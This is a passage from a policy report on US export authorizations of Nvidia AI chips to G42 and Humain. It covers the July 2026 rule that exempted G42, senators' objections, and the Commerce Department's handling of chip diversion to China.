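| A four-GPU board | 140,000 |
| A 72-GPU rack | 2,520,000 |

The last reading can't be right. G42 alone would receive about five years of the UAE's entire reported allowance, and a 100-megawatt site would have only about 40 watts for each GPU. The department's phrase "Blackwell chips (GB300s)" and CNBC's estimate that 35,000 chips were worth $1 billion, or about $29,000 each, fit single GPUs best. The two-GPU reading is harder to rule out. The department also approved the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s without publishing a formula for converting other chips.

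Microsoft's figure caused a similar problem. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), reported that Microsoft could ship more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, but that figure counted A100 equivalents, so the number of actual GB300s must be much lower. At Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's rate of 2.5 H100s to one GB200, 60,400 A100s would equal only about 24,000 GB300s even if A100s were as fast as H100s, and they are slower. So G42 got permission to buy more computing power in November than Microsoft did in September.

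### Humain's partners and first chips

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a strategic AI partnership during the crown prince's visit that was to include supplies of advanced chips, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *US Plans to Approve Sale of Chips to Saudi AI Venture Humain* (2025) reported that Bloomberg's sources had expected the American government to "look favorably" on a negotiated volume of chips. That is a weaker commitment than a guaranteed quota. Saudi Arabia also raised its US investment pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion.

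Humain announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia units over three years in Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to The Daily Tribune's *Saudi AI firm Humain inks Nvidia deal as US allows chip sales*. The approved 35,000 are just under 6 percent of that, although any chips Humain installs in the United States would not need an export license.

Humain's American partners have different roles:

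- AMD and Cisco formed a joint venture with Humain that plans up to 1 gigawatt of AI infrastructure by 2030. The video company Luma AI will be the customer for its first 100 megawatts, according to The American Bazaar.
- Humain and xAI plan a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia.
- Qualcomm agreed to supply its own AI chips for 200 megawatts of capacity starting in 2026, as Fortune (2025) reported.

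These deals tie Humain closely to American technology, but suppliers and customers don't control a data center the way its operator does. xAI might run the machines at its joint site, but the partnership announcement doesn't establish that it will.

Humain's promise not to buy Huawei equipment binds only Humain and covers its suppliers, not its customers. Other Saudi companies use Chinese AI, including the oil company Aramco, which Fortune reported had been vocal about using models from companies such as DeepSeek. Running these models on Saudi computers does not by itself give their developers access to the chips, but it shows that Humain's promise is not national policy.

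Earlier in 2025 Humain had said it had regulatory approval for its American chips, but RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* noted that this approval was local. The company was then building data centers in Riyadh and Dammam, each planned to start at 100 megawatts. After the American authorization, its first shipment of Nvidia's latest chips arrived in December 2025, Arabian Business reported. Some government services were reportedly using the new hardware by mid-2026, according to Just Security. Its July 2026 review of the Gulf record mentions no second approval for Humain.

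### The UAE's slower deliveries

In November 2025, the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward* hailed the "immediate export" of chips to the UAE. Almost six months later, on May 8, 2026, Ambassador Al Otaiba announced that the first batch had arrived and more were coming, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He linked the shipment to the November approval, according to Ata, in *Al Otaiba*. The chips were Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the same family as the GB300, according to the South China Morning Post. Microsoft already had thousands of advanced Nvidia chips in the country. Just Security says that this batch, of undisclosed size, was all that had reached G42 before July 2026.

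The two governments were still discussing security after the department approved G42's chips. Their working group on the partnership held its first interagency meeting four months later, on March 26, 2026. Washington called its commitments "ironclad" but tied continued access to "demonstrable security compliance," according to the joint release published by UAE Preferred. The two sides also discussed how to make licensing more predictable. This may be the working group that Reuters' source had described in May 2025, which was meant to settle the security requirements. If so, it first met after the department had granted the biggest Emirati approval.

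Another Emirati company, Aleria, finalized an agreement with Nvidia in March for infrastructure using Blackwell Ultra chips (The National, 2026). The November authorization named only G42 and Humain, so Aleria needed separate permission. License requirements for the UAE stayed in force until July 10, when *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) exempted some recipients.

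### Did the UAE match the chips with American investment?

Lutnick had promised that the UAE would match the chips it received with chips in the United States, but in October 2025 Bloomberg described an arrangement in which the UAE would invest a dollar for every dollar's worth of chips. If the UAE received $1 billion worth of chips and spent $1 billion on an American data center, part of that money would pay for land, buildings and power equipment, so the American site would get fewer chips than the Emirati one. If other kinds of investment count, the UAE might meet the requirement without putting any chips in the United States.

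The UAE has spent money on American AI. G42 says it has computing sites in California, Minnesota, Texas and New York, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised in November that it would keep matching in America what it builds in the UAE. UAE Preferred lists Emirati funding for the Stargate project and for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Buying a stake in an AI company may help that company pay for chips, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular data center will be built.

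Lutnick reviewed the investments with Khaldoon Al Mubarak, a senior Emirati official, on June 5, 2026. The progress report they looked at showed the UAE "significantly ahead" of its first-year targets, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). But the embassy did not publish the targets, and the $1.4 trillion pledge it described also covers energy, aviation and an aluminum smelter in Oklahoma. An outsider would need the number of chips each side had installed to test Lutnick's claim, but neither government has released those figures.

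## Why did G42 stop needing licenses in 2026, and who objected?

The Commerce Department exempted G42 by name in a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026. It said the change recognized the UAE's help against Iran and its investment in the United States. Some of the department's staff had reportedly warned that the technology could end up in China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked whether Emirati money in a Trump family business had influenced the decision. By late autumn, senators from both parties were also questioning how Lutnick had enforced the controls on Nvidia's chips elsewhere.

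### How the rule freed G42

BIS sorts countries into groups that help determine what needs a license. The rule, published in the Federal Register on July 14, removed the UAE from two groups that face extra restrictions, D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missile technology). It also added the UAE to A:5, the group of closely trusted countries that can receive many controlled goods without an individual license.

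BIS was then enforcing its AI chip license requirement only for certain country groups, including D:4. Removing the UAE from D:4 would, on its own, have let almost any company there buy chips without a license. The department therefore wrote a special provision that kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted a list of recipients, including G42 and its cloud computing subsidiary, Core42.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Other sensitive goods under the A:5 exception | End date |
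|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Eligible | None given |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license | Eligible | None given |
| G42 and Core42 | No license | Not eligible | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX | License needed, with favorable review | Not eligible | None given |
| Other companies | License needed unless BIS approves them | Not eligible unless BIS approves them | None given |

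The exception in the third column, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers some military items, satellites and equipment for civil nuclear power. The law firm Steptoe warned exporters that G42 and Core42 cannot use it. Some critics of the rule overlooked this limit.

BIS "intends to favorably review" license applications to send semiconductors and servers to the UAE when they involve MGX, a state-backed investment company. Because MGX still needs licenses, the department can still attach conditions to its chips, which it can no longer do for G42's new purchases.

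### What conditions remain?

The rule requires both the company that receives the chips and every end user to be on the approved list. G42 would need a license to give some of its chips to an unlisted Emirati company. Even G42's other subsidiaries may need their own approval, because the rule extends an American company's exemption to its subsidiaries but contains no such provision for G42.

The exemption also leaves in place Part 744 of the export regulations, which requires licenses for certain dangerous uses and restricted buyers. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive American goods.

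The rule does not require an American operator, set a security standard for G42's data centers, impose reporting duties specific to G42 or limit the number of chips. It also lists no addresses for G42 or Core42, so the exemption is not tied to the Abu Dhabi campus. The May 2025 framework and G42's Regulated Technology Environment still contain Emirati security promises, but the rule does not make the exemption depend on either, and Lutnick had told the Senate that the framework was not legally binding.

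The rule also doesn't explain whether a customer who rents computing power over a network counts as an end user. Just Security concluded in August that the change had removed the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centers, which had been conditions of export licenses that no longer applied. It also expected model weights to become harder to protect because the US government would have less visibility and less legal authority.

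The April 2027 deadline gives Washington some leverage, though any chips G42 has received by then will already be in its data centers. According to the rule's introduction, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the deadline or apply again to stay on the list. A stricter note in the binding text ends their exemption automatically unless BIS announces otherwise.

The rule does not define "US company." Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which would give Washington more oversight, according to Just Security. But those investors could own G42 without controlling its chips. If G42 became American on paper and kept the same managers and data centers, it could count as one of the American companies that Lutnick had promised would run the chips.

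Companies that want to join the list apply to BIS. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The procedure does not mention the Defense or Energy departments.

### The department's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the UAE's new status to the country's defense partnership with the United States and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US operation against Iran. The announcement also cites the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. Neither the announcement nor the rule includes a statement from Lutnick.

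The press treated the war as the main reason. *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, described the chip access as a reward for military aid. Freifeld (2026), in the Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, wrote that the UAE was becoming more important to Washington's strategy toward Iran and that the change would also create revenue for American technology companies.

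The UAE's military help is a reason to reward it, but does not show that G42 can keep Chinese customers off its chips. On that point, the rule says that the UAE has become "a regional leader" in export controls and has long worked with the United States to protect technology. It includes no inspection results or assessment of G42 to support this.

The economic reasons were trade and investment. The rule describes the UAE as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and puts Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, without separating money already spent from money pledged. The UAE also reaffirmed its May 2025 promise to match its data centers with investment in American ones.

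BIS issued the rule without asking for public comment, as export control law allows, and classed it as "not significant." It expected about 50 fewer license applications a year, which would save $950 in paperwork. The number of applications is a poor measure of the stakes, since a single approval can cover tens of thousands of chips, as G42's did in November 2025.

### Warnings from staff and Warren's letter

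Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*, published in July, reported that the administration ignored warnings from career Commerce Department staff when it opened up access for the UAE. Politico relied on three former officials who knew about the staff reports and two other people familiar with the matter. The reports are not public, so outsiders can't tell how strong their evidence was or whether they dealt with G42's data centers specifically.

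Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, drew on Politico's account in an August 5 letter to Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She objected first to the UAE's place in A:5. The UAE belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate export controls among their members: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological weapons) and the Wassenaar Arrangement (for conventional arms and dual-use goods). Warren wrote that every other country in A:5 belongs to at least one, and that the UAE had not tried to join.

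The department's own table of countries supports her claim about membership. It has columns for all four groups, but the UAE is marked only in the column for A:5. Membership would have committed the UAE to coordinate its rules with other suppliers, though it would not have proved that the UAE enforces them well.

Her second objection was that the UAE has long been a transshipment hub, through which traders send controlled goods on to China and other countries in the Middle East. The rule reflects the same danger, since it describes BIS working with Emirati authorities to stop illicit buyers from exploiting the country's ports and new status. This history is a good reason to worry about small, easily resold goods, but it is a weaker reason to worry about chips in a running data center, and it has little bearing on remote access.

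Warren also quoted a Wall Street Journal report that intercepted messages had led American officials to believe China hoped to steal technology and AI algorithms through its ties to G42. That would be more relevant to the data centers than the smuggling history, but the quoted passage does not establish that G42 cooperated or that China succeeded.

Warren's letter overstates G42's access. She wrote that the company had received license-free access to AI chips "and other sensitive U.S. technology," but the rule lets it receive only advanced computing items without a license. The Emirati government and the eight American companies got the wider access.

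She asked Lutnick for any analysis the department had done before the change, including any analysis of the risk that China's military or intelligence agencies could use chips sent to G42. She also asked whether the departments of Defense, State and Energy had taken part and whether any had objected. The answers would show whether officials had considered the staff's warnings and disagreed, or had never examined the risk closely.

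### What did the United States get in return?

Just Security mainly criticized the bargain, finding no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, two of the article's three authors, had thought in 2025 that the risk of much smaller sales was manageable. They and their co-author wrote that companies such as G42 could buy millions of chips under the new rule.

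They did not expect that to happen soon, because the war would make companies slow to build in the region and G42 had less talent and capacity than the American hyperscalers. They noted that Emirati investors might also prefer projects abroad, such as a data center near Paris. MGX had increased its investment in that data center, whose main customer is the French AI company Mistral.

The article also offered a possible defense of the administration. Washington may have wanted to bring a rich and militarily useful country closer while its other partnerships in the region, especially with Israel, were strained. But the article predicted that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states would ask for the same treatment. The July rule changed nothing for Saudi Arabia, so Humain did not get G42's exemption.

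### The World Liberty Financial allegation

In her letter, Warren also raised a possible conflict of interest involving World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company affiliated with the Trump family. Citing the Wall Street Journal, she wrote that Emirati entities tied to Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, had reportedly invested half a billion dollars in the company in 2025 and taken seats on its board. The sheikh then reportedly sought approval for advanced chips in meetings with American officials. Warren questioned whether the president's business interests were influencing the Commerce Department.

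MGX is separately connected to World Liberty through USD1, a stablecoin that World Liberty issues. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, in this case one dollar. MGX used USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story reposted by ChinaTechNews. Warren responded to the July rule by calling for Lutnick to testify about it.

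The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in February that the administration denied any conflict, saying that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that "there are no conflicts of interest." The denial came five months before the July rule, so it addresses the general accusation but not Warren's questions about that decision. Even if a trust keeps Trump from managing the assets, he can still have a financial interest in them.

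The investment came before the UAE's access to chips, but no public document shows that it influenced the rule. The Iran war gave the administration another motive, and the May 2025 framework had already promised cooperation on AI.

### The Nvidia inquiry and the November rule

The autumn scrutiny of Lutnick began with a different problem, Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips through other countries. On November 11, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported in Axios that, according to sources, Trump had approved action three times and Lutnick had held it up. A day later, *White House weighs Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s ouster amid Nvidia export concerns* (Reuters, 2026) reported that his job was at risk. Lawmakers were criticizing him for leaving Chinese companies off a trade blacklist and for what they considered weak oversight of Nvidia's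 exports. Trump said he would keep Lutnick.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the most detailed public complaint on November 16. Her letter, in the committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), centers on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that acquired advanced Nvidia chips. She alleged that the Commerce Department had resisted months of warnings about Megaspeed from the Treasury, State and Defense departments. She also cited reports that the Commerce Department had suspended an investigation of the company after Nvidia's general counsel got in touch. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former officials similarly alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

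Cantwell also accused the department of refusing to close the remote-access loophole. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had announced a rule on that loophole the day before. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the Nvidia affair. BIS said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. That is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own rule, and it fits the reports that Lutnick had resisted new curbs, though it doesn't confirm them.

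The rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. It also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. American-headquartered recipients in those countries are exempt, but the exporter must report the transactions.

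The UAE is not one of the five, so G42 kept its exemption. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a license for chips that G42 can buy without one. But the part of the rule about Chinese customers probably applies to G42. Morrison Foerster describes it as an end-use control, and the July rule kept the end-use controls in Part 744 in force for everyone on the approved list. If the new control belongs to Part 744, G42 would need a license for chips in any data center that sold significant computing power to a Chinese company.

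That would restore some of the protection that, according to Just Security, had disappeared in July. How much it restores depends on what counts as significant and on whether G42 can recognize a Chinese customer that rents through a company outside China. The license requirement is also weaker than what Lutnick described in 2025, because it does not put an American company in charge of checking customers.

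### The hearing planned for December 17

Lutnick agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on December 10, then withdrew. On December 1 the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, called the withdrawal "troubling and potentially telling" and threatened to compel Lutnick to testify, according to *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article that draws on Politico. Scott also ordered that documents about Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro be preserved. That night a White House official said Lutnick would accept a new date.

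The format of Lutnick's testimony was less certain than the date. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December* that the committee had arranged a sworn, transcribed interview. The next day, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that Lutnick would testify voluntarily at a public hearing, but Ehsan (2026) reported in *I Have Nothing to Hide* that the committee had not yet agreed to make it public.

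On December 3, Cantwell asked the Senate Banking and Commerce committees to hold a joint public hearing. In the Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026), she argued that China was gaining access to American chips through transactions Lutnick's department had authorized, as well as through smuggling. Her letter does not mention the Gulf deals, but senators could use the same argument to ask about G42's exemption.

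### Is there any documented diversion from the Gulf sites?

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly documented case of chips from the Emirati or Saudi projects reaching China, or of Chinese companies renting them in breach of American rules. The accusations about Megaspeed, a different company in a different region, are not evidence about G42 or Humain.

The Financial Times report about G42, Huawei and Chinese missiles does not describe such a case either. According to Middle East Eye, the newspaper's sources said the technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight. The intelligence dates from 2022, before the chip deals.

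The lack of a documented violation is only modestly reassuring. G42's first shipment under the November 2025 approval had arrived by May 2026, which left little time for a violation to be discovered. Smuggled chips might eventually be found in China or mentioned in a court case, but evidence of who rented computing time is mainly in customer records, which the data centers do not publish.
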